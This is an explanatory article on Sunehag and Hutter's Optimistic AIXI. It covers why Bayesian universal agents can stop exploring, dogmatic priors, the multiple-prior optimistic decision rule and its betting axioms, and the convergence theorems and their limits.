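# Optimistic AIXI: Sunehag and Hutter's proposal for exploration by optimism in universal agents

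## AIXI, and why it can stop exploring

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. When it discounts future rewards geometrically, it can stop exploring too early and earn less reward than its environment offers. To reduce this problem, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) proposed in *Optimistic AIXI* that the agent have several priors (sets of starting beliefs) instead of one, and act on whichever gives the highest expected reward.

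### The setting

At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all steps so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. The agent does not know the true environment, μ. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. The environment need not have a finite number of states, and it need not let the agent start again after a disaster.

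The value of a policy, in a given environment and after a given history, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards. Geometric discounting weights a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Writing r_k for the reward k steps ahead and E for the expectation,

V = (1 − γ) · E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …]

The factor 1 − γ only rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of 1/2 has value 1/2. V∗ is the value of the best policy. With γ = 0.9, rewards 44 or more steps ahead contribute less than 0.01 to the value in total. The agent's effective horizon is the number of steps beyond which rewards hardly matter, and under geometric discounting it stays the same as the agent ages.

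Since the agent does not know μ, it starts from a weighted mixture of candidates:

ξ = Σ w_ν ν

The sum runs over all computable environments ν, each with a positive weight w_ν. AIXI's weights favour simple environments, usually with w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on some chosen universal Turing machine, a computer able to run any program. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that gave the observed history a higher probability. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ after every history. No computer can run it exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard rather than a design.

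### What AIXI is known to satisfy

AIXI is defined to maximize value in ξ. A policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in all the candidate environments, so no policy has a higher average than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal: other agents may collect more reward in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. How much this guarantee, called Bayes-optimality, means depends on the weights, because an agent built with different weights would have the highest value under its own average.

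Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. If a rival seems to beat a given policy, the two must choose different actions at some history. An environment can produce exactly that history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it does not. This environment is computable, so it belongs to the class, and the rival does worse there.

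A more demanding standard asks whether the agent eventually does well in whichever environment it actually inhabits. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over a class of environments if, in every one of them, the gap between V∗ and the value of its own policy goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time goes to zero. The weak version lets the agent make bad mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time. (The strong version turns out to be out of reach for any deterministic policy over all computable environments.)

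Both versions measure the gap from the agent's current history. An agent in a trap it cannot escape therefore counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from there. Despite this leniency, AIXI does not meet even the weak version.

### Why the exploring stops

The mixture ξ gives every history at least w_μ times the probability that μ gives it, a property known as domination. So while AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but there is no comparable guarantee for actions it doesn't try.

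Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, and his proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. The version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses two actions and two environments.

In the barren environment, action β gives a reward of 1/2 and changes nothing. Action α sends the agent on an excursion that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Excursions last longer the later they start, so that all the rewards after an excursion that begins at step t ends contribute at most 1/t to the agent's value. With γ = 0.9, an excursion lasts 44 steps if it begins at step 100 and 88 steps if it begins at step 10,000.

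Suppose AIXI kept making such excursions forever. At the start of each one, its true value would be at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero. Its estimates of its own value become accurate, so its expected value at those moments would also shrink towards zero. But the history is always consistent with the barren environment, so that environment's weight never falls below its starting weight w. Always taking β earns 1/2 there, which gives an expected value of at least w/2 overall. Since AIXI maximises expected value, its own expected value can't fall below w/2. This is a contradiction, so the excursions must end at some step t_0.

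This is the right decision in the barren environment, but not in another environment that is identical up to t_0 and in which α afterwards gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI sees the same history in both, so it acts the same way. It takes β forever, and in the second environment it gets 1/2 per step when it could get 1. The gap stays at exactly 1/2, so its average does not go to zero either. AIXI had the true environment among its hypotheses from the start, but taking β can't distinguish the two environments, so the ratio between their weights never changes. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

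*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small numerical example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward of 1, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each finite i, counting from 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

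At the start, there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already pays. Trying it once, and going back to action 0 if it fails, has value 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Never trying it has value 0.5, so the agent explores. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, it can rule out all values of i up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever pay falls to 1/103. Even if success at any later date counted as a full value of 1, another trial would be worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. That is less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent stops trying action 1 and never finds out if the true i is, say, 150.

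The discount factor γ determines how soon the agent stops exploring. After a failure at step n, the chance that action 1 ever yields a reward is 1/(n+3), and another trial cannot be worthwhile once that chance falls below (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1 in 11, so a failure at step 9 or later ends exploration for good. For γ = 0.99 it is 1 in 101, which moves that point to step 99. A larger γ delays stopping, but for any fixed γ the threshold is above zero, and the chance of success eventually drops below it. Leike and Hutter make the general point that a discounting agent has to start exploiting early, before it knows much, and so relies on its prior.

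Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in finite-state environments where it can always get from any state to any other, provided its effective horizon grows without bound. Exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible fraction of a growing horizon. Under geometric discounting the horizon does not grow, and the guarantee fails. A growing horizon does not make AIXI asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, because the excursions in Orseau's construction lengthen with the horizon.

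AIXI may not be making a mistake when it stops exploring. *From AGI to ASI* presents this behaviour as a virtue, saying that AIXI explores when it expects exploring to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain. The journal version of Orseau's paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), grants that the suboptimal behaviour is still "the most rational one". That is right given the agent's own beliefs. In the example above, a person who shared the prior and the discount factor would also stop. But this defence depends entirely on the prior, and a universal prior can be very bad.

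### Priors that punish any departure

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior". They build it from an ordinary mixture ξ, any computable policy π, however poor, and a small number ε. They first define a punishing environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from it. They then form a new mixture that gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

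While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight between them, and the agent continues to assign the punishing environment probability 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, that is about 99%, and any departure from π has an expected value below 0.01. As long as the expected value of following π exceeds ε, AIXI's only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

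A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even on easy problems. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior stays with π and averages 1/3, while coin-flipping would average 1/2. On a row of slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that pays something. An extremely impatient agent, which looks only one step ahead, does well at the prediction task because it ignores any later punishment the prior predicts for leaving π.

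The dogmatic mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is as universal as the one it replaces. It corresponds to a different choice of universal Turing machine, one on which the punishing environment has a very short program. In most of algorithmic information theory that choice is harmless, because it changes the length of a string's shortest program, and the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence, by at most a constant. A predictor receives the next symbol whatever it guessed, so its early mistakes get corrected, but an agent observes only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter showed that no such invariance can hold for AIXI. An AIXI built on one machine can have an average score arbitrarily close to the worst possible when the environments are weighted using another machine.

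Leike and Hutter consider the bad machines unnatural, but ruling them out for that reason requires a definition of natural, which is hard to give. One possible rule is that the chosen machine and some reference machine should each need only a short program to imitate the other. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs just 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. In the other direction, the program's length depends mainly on how complicated π is, so a simple bad policy needs only a fairly short program and can pass the test. Even if the rule excluded these machines, it would only move the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

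Orseau's negative result holds for every universal prior, but it requires an environment that changes after the agent has stopped exploring. Leike and Hutter show that the agent can fail in ordinary tasks, but only with an unlucky or hostile choice of prior. Their result does not establish that a typical choice of machine makes the agent behave this badly.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, find a different fault in AIXI: it treats the agent as separate from the world it predicts. They extend the theory to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. To address the lack of exploration, Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to the agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies that remedy to Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts the values of its own actions and picks the highest. An earlier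 attempt to prove Self-AIXI asymptotically optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. Adding a small, fixed rate of random actions removes the need for these assumptions, but the agent is then proved asymptotically optimal only to within a margin that depends on the rate. Random exploration occasionally overrides the agent's choice, whereas Sunehag and Hutter change how the agent chooses, so that it acts on its most optimistic prior and tests that prior by doing so.

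## How the optimistic agent chooses, and the betting axioms behind the rule

The optimistic agent starts from a set Ξ of priors. After each history h, it takes the first action of the policy

π° = arg max_π max_{ξ∈Ξ} V^π_ξ(h)

The agent computes each policy's value under every prior in Ξ, takes the highest as the policy's score, and picks the policy with the highest score. If Ξ contains only one prior, the agent is AIXI.

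Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, assume that Ξ is finite and write the rule as an algorithm:

1. Begin with an empty history and a finite set Ξ of priors, each of which dominates μ.
2. Search over all pairs of a policy and a prior for the pair with the highest value, given the history so far. If several pairs tie, take any of them.
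3. Take the action that the winning policy gives for the current history.
4. Receive the observation and reward that μ produces.
5. Add the action, observation and reward to the history, and return to step 2.

The agent never removes a prior from the set. It updates each prior only by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does with its own, and doesn't rank the priors by how well they have predicted. It takes only the first action of the chosen policy. A different prior may give the highest expected value at the next step, so the agent's behaviour over time may not necessarily follow the optimal plan under any one prior.

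A more conventional way to use several priors is to average them, giving each prior ξ_i a weight p_i to form the mixture Σ p_i ξ_i. Each ξ_i is a weighted sum of environments, so the mixture is one too, and before the first action a policy's value in it is Σ p_i V^π_{ξ_i}. Bayes' rule then updates the weights p_i and the environment weights within each ξ_i. The result is an ordinary Bayesian agent with a single prior, which can stop exploring like any other. Taking the maximum over the priors gives a different agent because no fixed set of weights reproduces it.

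Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the difference with two options, one that returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another that returns between 0.2 and 0.85. An agent that spreads its belief evenly over each range expects 0.75 from the first and 0.525 from the second, so it takes the first. The optimistic agent compares the highest possible returns, 0.8 and 0.85, and takes the second. It would never try an option that returns between 0 and 0.3, because even the best case is worse than what it can get elsewhere.

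### The line environment

Sunehag and Hutter's example has six states in a row, s1 to s6, and two actions, left and right. Choosing left at s1 or right at s6 leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts at s1, where the reward is 0, and the reward is −1 in each of s2 to s5. At s6, the reward at every step is +1 in environment ν1 and −1 in environment ν2. The agent cannot learn which environment it is in until it reaches s6.

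They give no discount factor, so take γ = 0.9. The figures below are plain discounted sums, without the factor 1 − γ. In ν1, the best policy walks to s6 and stays there:

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 0.6561/(1 − 0.9) = 3.12

In ν2, an agent that walks to s6, finds the −1 and walks back collects −1 nine times:

−(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^8) = −6.13

Staying at s1 is worth 0 in both.

Neither environment is simpler than the other, so a prior based on simplicity gives them roughly equal weight. With weights of exactly 1/2, the trip has a value of −1.50 and the agent stays at s1. Staying reveals nothing about s6, so the weights never change and the agent never goes. If ν1 is the true environment, the agent's value remains 3.12 below the optimum. A single prior would have to put a weight of about 0.66 on ν1 for the agent to go. With equal weights, the agent goes once γ reaches about 0.93. But going right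 is already the best policy in ν1 when γ is above about 0.84, so between these two values the equal-weight agent wrongly stays at s1 if ν1 is true.

An optimistic agent might instead have two priors, which put weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on ν1. The trip is worth 2.20 under the first prior and −5.20 under the second. The agent uses the higher value, so it makes the trip. The average of the two priors is the equal-weight prior under which a Bayesian agent stays at s1, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from the decision rule.

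The agent recalculates at every step but doesn't turn back before s6. Under the 0.9 prior, going on from s2 is worth 3.55, since the agent has already passed one of the bad states. The reward at s6 reveals the true environment, and both priors then put all their weight on it. If the reward is +1, the agent stays at s6. If it is −1, the agent walks back to s1 and stays there, having lost 6.13 compared with never leaving s1.

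For someone who thinks the two environments are equally likely, this was a bad gamble, with an expected loss of 1.50. The argument for it is that the optimist's mistake in ν2 ends after nine bad steps, while the equal-weight agent's mistake in ν1 loses it a reward of 1 at nearly every step, forever. Whether that is a good reason to go depends on whether γ = 0.9 describes what the designer wants or just makes planning easier.

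Sunehag and Hutter also show that an agent with a single prior will explore if the prior includes a third environment, ν3, in which s6 gives a very high reward. (They name ν2 as the environment in which exploring is optimal, but only ν1 fits.) Suppose that reward is 3 and each environment has weight 1/3. The trip's value under the mixture is then 4.41, more than the agent could get in ν1 or ν2, so the agent goes. But the designer has to bias the prior by adding an environment that there may be no other reason to include. With a set of priors, only one needs to be optimistic at any given time.

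### Why a rational agent usually has one prior

The standard theory of rational choice appears to rule out the optimistic agent, because it says that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had a single set of probabilities and maximised expected value. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derived a version of this result from how an agent accepts and rejects bets. They built on the work of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who had treated probabilities as fair betting odds.

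In their setting, the agent is about to see one of m symbols. A bet is a list of numbers x = (x_1, …, x_m), where x_j is the reward the agent receives if symbol j appears. A negative number is a loss. The bet −x is the other side of x, with every gain and loss reversed. The 2015 article gives two sets of axioms:

| | Strict rationality | Rational optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent finds every bet acceptable, rejectable or both | The agent accepts or rejects every bet, never both |
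| The two sides of a bet | x is acceptable exactly when −x is rejectable | If the agent rejects x, it does not reject −x |
| Combining bets | Adding or scaling up acceptable bets gives an acceptable bet | Adding or scaling up rejected bets gives a rejected bet |
| Certain outcomes | The agent accepts a sure gain | The agent rejects a sure loss |

Sunehag and Hutter prove from the strict axioms that there are probabilities p_1, …, p_m such that the agent accepts every bet with Σ p_i x_i > 0 and rejects every bet with Σ p_i x_i < 0. These probabilities are unique when required to sum to 1.

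The proof is geometric. With two symbols, every bet is a point on a plane. The axiom on combining bets makes the acceptable bets a convex region that spreads out from the origin. The symmetry axiom makes the rejectable bets the mirror image of that region, and completeness means the two regions cover the whole plane. They can overlap only along their edges, because otherwise the agent would find every bet acceptable, including sure losses, which the other axioms forbid. So a line through the origin separates them, and its slope gives the probabilities. With more symbols, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions.

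Probabilities follow only if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it has an opinion on every possible bet. Sunehag and Hutter point out in the 2011 paper that someone choosing between two pizza companies with equally good pizzas and equal prices needs only a belief about which is more often on time, and no actual probabilities.

The same scheme also covers learning. Suppose the agent can bet on a pair of horse races and already knows who won the first. A bet on the second race is then a bet on both races that pays nothing for any first-race result other than the one that occurred. Applying the original probabilities to such bets gives Bayes' rule.

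Choosing a policy for the next T steps can be treated as choosing a bet. Each possible history replaces a symbol, and the discounted reward in that history is the bet's payoff. The probabilities now also depend on the policy. An agent that follows the strict axioms then chooses the policy with the highest expected value under a single prior, as AIXI does.

### What changes when both sides may be acceptable

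Under the strict axioms, an agent that accepts x for certain must reject −x. The optimistic axioms drop this requirement but still require an agent that rejects x to accept −x. In the abstract of their 2012 paper, Sunehag and Hutter describe this change as replacing the symmetry between accepting and rejecting with optimism.

The result is a set P of probability vectors rather than a single vector. The agent accepts a bet if its expected value is positive under at least one vector in P, and rejects it if its expected value is negative under every vector in P. On the plane of two-symbol bets, the rejected region shrinks from half the plane to a wedge.

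These axioms allow the optimistic rule but don't require it. Suppose P contains two vectors, which give the first symbol probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent must choose between the bets (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). The agent prefers one bet to another if it would accept the first minus the second. Here it would accept either bet minus the other, so the axioms permit either choice. The optimistic rule picks (1, 0), because its highest expected value is 0.6, compared with 0.54 for (0, 0.9). Sunehag and Hutter prove that the bet this rule picks is always at least as good as every other by the agent's own preferences, so the axioms always permit that choice.

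One objection is that such an agent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. With the same two vectors, it accepts the bet (0.9, −1.1), because that bet is worth 0.54 − 0.44 = 0.10 if the first symbol has probability 0.6. It also accepts (−1.1, 0.9), which is worth 0.10 if that probability is 0.4. Together the two bets lose 0.2 whichever symbol appears. An agent with a single probability wouldn't accept both, because the first bet is favorable only if the first symbol is more than 55% likely, and the second only if it is less than 45% likely.

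Sunehag and Hutter reply that the agent faces one decision at a time, so accepting both sides does not necessarily expose it to such combinations. If someone offered the two bets as a package, the axioms would make the agent refuse. The full decision rule gives some further protection, because the sure loss arises only if the agent judges each bet in isolation, and the rule counts all future rewards, including payoffs still pending. Suppose the agent has accepted (0.9, −1.1) and is then offered (−1.1, 0.9) before the symbol appears. Accepting would guarantee a total of −0.2, while declining is worth 0.10 under the more hopeful vector, so the agent declines.

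Their other reply is that an agent may see the outcome only if it accepts the bet, and what it learns early on can earn it more later. To extend the example, suppose the chance of the first symbol is fixed but unknown. One prior is equivalent to having already seen that symbol in 6 out of 10 draws, and the other to having seen it in 4 out of 10. If the true chance is 1/2, each accepted bet loses 0.1 on average. After ten more draws that split evenly, the chance is 0.55 under one prior and 0.45 under the other, neither bet has a positive expected value any longer, and the agent stops. It has lost about 1 while learning this. An agent that treated 0.6 and 0.4 as fixed would keep losing for as long as the bets were offered. If the true chance had been 0.7, the same willingness to bet would have been profitable from the start.

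Sunehag and Hutter consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can plan its whole life in advance, which real agents can't do. A discount factor of 0.99999 gives an effective horizon of about 100,000 steps, far too many to search, so an actual program might plan only to the end of one game of Pac-Man even though its designer cares about a thousand games. Maximising expected value over one game ignores the benefit of learning things that would help in the others, and optimism makes up for some of this. This is a good argument for optimism in agents with a shortened horizon, but a much weaker one for an ideal agent whose discount factor exactly matches its designer's preferences, since that agent already gives learning the correct value according to its own beliefs.

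### The cautious rule

Economists have more often used sets of priors to model caution. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability explains this, because black and red from urn B would both have to be less than 50% likely.

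In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people consider a set of priors for urn B and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If the chance of black ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $40 under this rule, compared with $50 for urn A. Sunehag and Hutter's optimist would value the same bet at $60 and choose urn B.

The cautious and optimistic agents also differ over hedging. If a fair coin decides which colour to bet on from urn B, the chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth $50. A cautious agent prefers this bet to naming a colour, while the optimist prefers to name one. Gilboa and Schmeidler make the preference for hedging one of their axioms. Swapping the roles of accepting and rejecting in Sunehag and Hutter's axioms also yields a cautious agent, which accepts a bet only if it is favourable in expectation under every probability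 vector.

A cautious agent has a problem similar to the sure-loss problem, because it can turn down a sure gain. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 again, it rejects both (1.1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1.1), since each has an expected value of −0.10 under one of the vectors. Accepting both would have gained it 0.2 for certain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used bets offered in sequence to argue that a perfectly rational agent never has a set of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, replied that an agent with such a set can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

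Both rules depart from de Finetti's theory of betting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he held that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. The statistician C.A.B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a large theory on Smith's objection. A cautious agent violates de Finetti's requirement by refusing both to buy and to sell at the same price. An optimistic agent satisfies the requirement and departs from the standard theory only because it is willing to do both.

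Sunehag and Hutter argue that their agent should be optimistic because, unlike a forecaster, it has to take risks to gain the experience it learns from. In Ellsberg's example, an agent that may draw many times learns something useful from urn B and nothing from urn A. This argument supports optimism when the agent will face similar choices again and can tolerate being wrong, but it gives no reason to prefer urn B for a single draw.

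### Using several universal Turing machines

Some universal Turing machines give AIXI a very bad prior, but every machine's prior dominates all computable environments and so can belong to Ξ. Sunehag and Hutter suggest choosing a finite number of machines that seem natural and putting all their priors in Ξ, instead of relying on one machine. For example, one machine could be based on the programming language C, another on Haskell, and another on the lambda calculus, a minimal formal system for computing with functions. Sunehag and Hutter say this eases the problem but doesn't fully resolve it.

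Averaging the machines' priors would achieve less, because the average of several universal priors is itself a universal prior. The designer would again be relying on a single prior, and would also have to choose the weights arbitrarily.

A set of priors protects the agent well against priors that are too pessimistic. Suppose Ξ contains an ordinary mixture and a dogmatic prior built from that mixture. On its own, the dogmatic prior can trap AIXI in a bad policy. But its punishing environment never gives more reward than the ordinary mixture does, so no policy has a higher value under the dogmatic prior than under the mixture. Because the agent uses the highest value across Ξ, it acts as if the dogmatic prior were not there.

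The designer still has to decide which machines count as natural. Sunehag and Hutter have also proposed having the agent learn a suitable machine. In the abstract of their 2014 paper *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (listed in Hutter's *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*), they accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary and describe a procedure that searches for one on which both the environment and good policies have short programs.

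Taking the maximum over priors does not protect the agent from a prior that overestimates reward. If the designer of the line environment's agent adds a hundred more priors, each with a weight of 0.1 on ν1, the agent still sets off, because the trip's value is 2.20 under the one prior with a weight of 0.9. A single badly chosen machine can therefore determine the agent's behaviour even if the priors from all the other machines favour a different choice. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 limits the damage somewhat, since no environment can then offset a tiny probability with an enormous reward.

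How long such a prior controls the agent's actions depends on how much weight it gives to the true environment, μ. Suppose that, on one machine, the program for an environment with a large reward is 20 bits shorter than the program for μ. That environment starts with about a million times the weight of μ. If every observation is twice as likely under μ, the two weights are equal after 20 observations. But if the reward is due only after a long wait, the two environments may predict the same observations until then, so that the agent learns nothing while it waits. When the reward fails to appear, the weight shifts to environments that still fit the history, and some of these may offer the same reward at a later date. The agent keeps waiting until the environments with a later reward have too little weight to make waiting look better than its other actions.

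## What has been proved about convergence and errors

Sunehag and Hutter proved that the optimistic agent eventually does almost as well as any agent could from its current history, if its priors meet two conditions. One theorem is for a single prior, which covers AIXI, and another is for a finite set of priors. Values are again plain discounted sums, so with rewards between 0 and 1 they lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

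### One prior

One condition is that the prior ξ dominates μ, so that ξ(h) ≥ c·μ(h) for some constant c > 0 and every history h. The other is optimism: with probability 1, there is a time after which V∗_ξ(h_t) ≥ V∗_μ(h_t), where h_t is the history up to step t. In words, the best policy under the prior has at least as high a value as the best policy in the true environment. If both conditions hold, then for every ε > 0 there is, with probability 1, a time after which AIXI's policy π always satisfies

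V^π_μ(h_t) ≥ V∗_μ(h_t) − ε

The proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It applies to ξ and μ, each combined with the agent's policy, because domination ensures that any event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. The theorem then implies that their predictions merge, meaning that the total variation distance d between them goes to zero with probability 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to any event in the agent's future, however remote.

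The predictions of ξ approach those of μ because the ratio ξ(h_t)/μ(h_t) converges to a positive number. In μ, the expected ratio after the next observation equals the current ratio, and a non-negative quantity with that property converges with probability 1. The limit is positive because domination keeps the ratio above c. As the ratio settles, each new observation becomes about equally likely under ξ and μ.

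No discounted sum of rewards exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so merging also limits the error in the agent's estimate of its own value:

|V^π_μ(h_t) − V^π_ξ(h_t)| ≤ d/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value once d is below 0.01. Once the right-hand side is below ε,

V^π_μ(h_t) ≥ V^π_ξ(h_t) − ε = V∗_ξ(h_t) − ε ≥ V∗_μ(h_t) − ε

The equality holds because AIXI follows the best policy under ξ, and the last inequality is the optimism condition. In Orseau's counterexample, only the optimism condition fails. AIXI correctly expects about 5 from taking β forever, but the best policy in the second environment gets 10.

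The theorem doesn't bound the time to convergence, which can be extremely long with a universal prior. For passive prediction, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that a predictor using a universal prior makes at most about 140 errors in total on a sequence generated by a 100-bit program, but that its probability for the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

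### Several priors

The theorem for a finite set Ξ requires every prior to dominate μ, each with its own constant. Only one prior needs to be optimistic at each step, and which one can change. This optimism condition only has to hold from some time on. In the line environment, the more hopeful prior gives the trip a value of 2.20, below the true best value of 3.12, so the condition fails at the start. It holds once the agent has seen the reward at s6.

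Every prior in Ξ merges with μ along the histories that the optimistic policy π° produces, and since Ξ is finite, there is a time by which all of them are as close to μ as required. But the equality in the single-prior proof no longer holds, because the agent may act on one prior now and another at the next step, so π° need not be the best policy under any of them.

Sunehag and Hutter solve this by constructing an artificial environment, ν̂. After each history, ν̂ takes its next-step probabilities from whichever prior the agent is acting on at that point. They prove by induction that π° has at least as high a value in ν̂ as any policy has under any prior in Ξ:

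1. Start with an environment that follows the agent's current prior forever.
2. From the next step on, replace it with the prior that the agent acts on then. The agent chooses that prior because its best value is at least as high as any other's, so the replacement cannot lower the value.
3. Repeat this for every later step. The result is ν̂.

It remains to show that ν̂ is close to μ. Suppose the priors' values for π° differ by less than δ after every history. Each change of prior then alters the expected remaining value by less than δ, and discounting keeps the total below δ/(1 − γ). Adding the difference between the priors and μ gives at most δ + δ/(1 − γ), or 11δ for γ = 0.9. To come within 0.1 of the optimum, the priors therefore have to agree to within about 0.009. (Merging gives this agreement only along the history that actually occurs, but the probability of reaching a continuation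 on which the priors disagree goes to zero, so the conclusion survives.)

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to show that universal priors from different machines almost surely become equivalent as data accumulate. For an agent, this covers only the data that its own policy produces, so the priors may still disagree about actions it never takes.

### What the optimism condition requires

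If μ is one of the priors in Ξ, the optimism condition holds trivially, because V∗_μ is one of the values the agent compares. But a designer who could put the true environment on a short list would have little need for universal priors. More typically, μ is one component of each mixture, which guarantees domination but very little optimism. For example, if a mixture currently gives μ a weight of 0.001 and V∗_μ is 10, V∗_ξ is only guaranteed to be at least 0.01.

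The agent cannot check the condition either, because V∗_μ depends on the results of actions it may never have tried. In Orseau's example, an agent that keeps taking β and whose highest value is 5 meets the condition in the barren environment but not in the other, and it has no evidence about which one it is in.

The condition is also close to a restatement of the theorem's conclusion. If the agent converges to the optimum, then by merging, the value of π° under each prior is nearly V∗_μ, and the best value under that prior is at least as high. So given domination, the agent converges exactly when the optimism condition holds up to an error that goes to zero. The theorem therefore describes precisely what must be true for the agent to succeed, but gives the designer no way to make it true. Adding priors helps somewhat, because an extra prior can raise the highest value at a given history but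 never lower it.

### Why it must fail in some environments

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Their proof starts with an environment in which the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best value is 5. Whenever a policy takes "down" three times in a row, its value at the start of the run is at most 0.729 × 5, or about 3.6. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can do this only finitely many times, so after some step T it never does it again.

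A second environment is identical until T. After T, up still gives 1/2, but the third down in a row gives 1, and so does every down after that. The policy never takes down three times in a row, so its history is the same in both environments and its value stays at or below 5. Taking down forever would be worth 8.1. Other discount functions may need longer runs, but the gap is always at least a quarter of the maximum value. The second environment is computable even if the policy is not, because a program for it needs only T and the length of the run.

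The optimistic agent is deterministic once it has a fixed rule for breaking ties, and universal priors dominate every computable environment. So for any finite set of universal priors, the optimism condition must fail in some computable environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a randomising agent can avoid this result by exploring forever with a probability that goes to zero.

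Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in every computable environment. This includes any deterministic program that approximates the optimistic agent. For each such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent's action differs from the policy's and 0 when it matches. The policy always gets 0 there, although a different action would earn 1 at every step. They also showed that if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic policy, even an incomputable one, is weakly optimal over all computable environments.

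### Priors whose probabilities sum to less than one

Sunehag and Hutter offer priors from several universal Turing machines as an example of their multiple-prior theorem, but these priors don't quite fit. Some programs on a universal machine stop producing output, so the probabilities that a universal prior gives to the possible next observations can sum to less than 1. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is about probabilities that sum to 1, and Sunehag and Hutter apply it without discussing the difference.

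A construction by Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, closes the gap. They add one observation, interpreted as the agent's death, and give it all the missing probability. Once it occurs, it repeats forever with a reward of 0. The result is a proper probability distribution, and they prove that every policy keeps its original value. Ordinary histories also keep their probabilities, so the completed prior still dominates μ. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem therefore applies, and the convergence proof holds.

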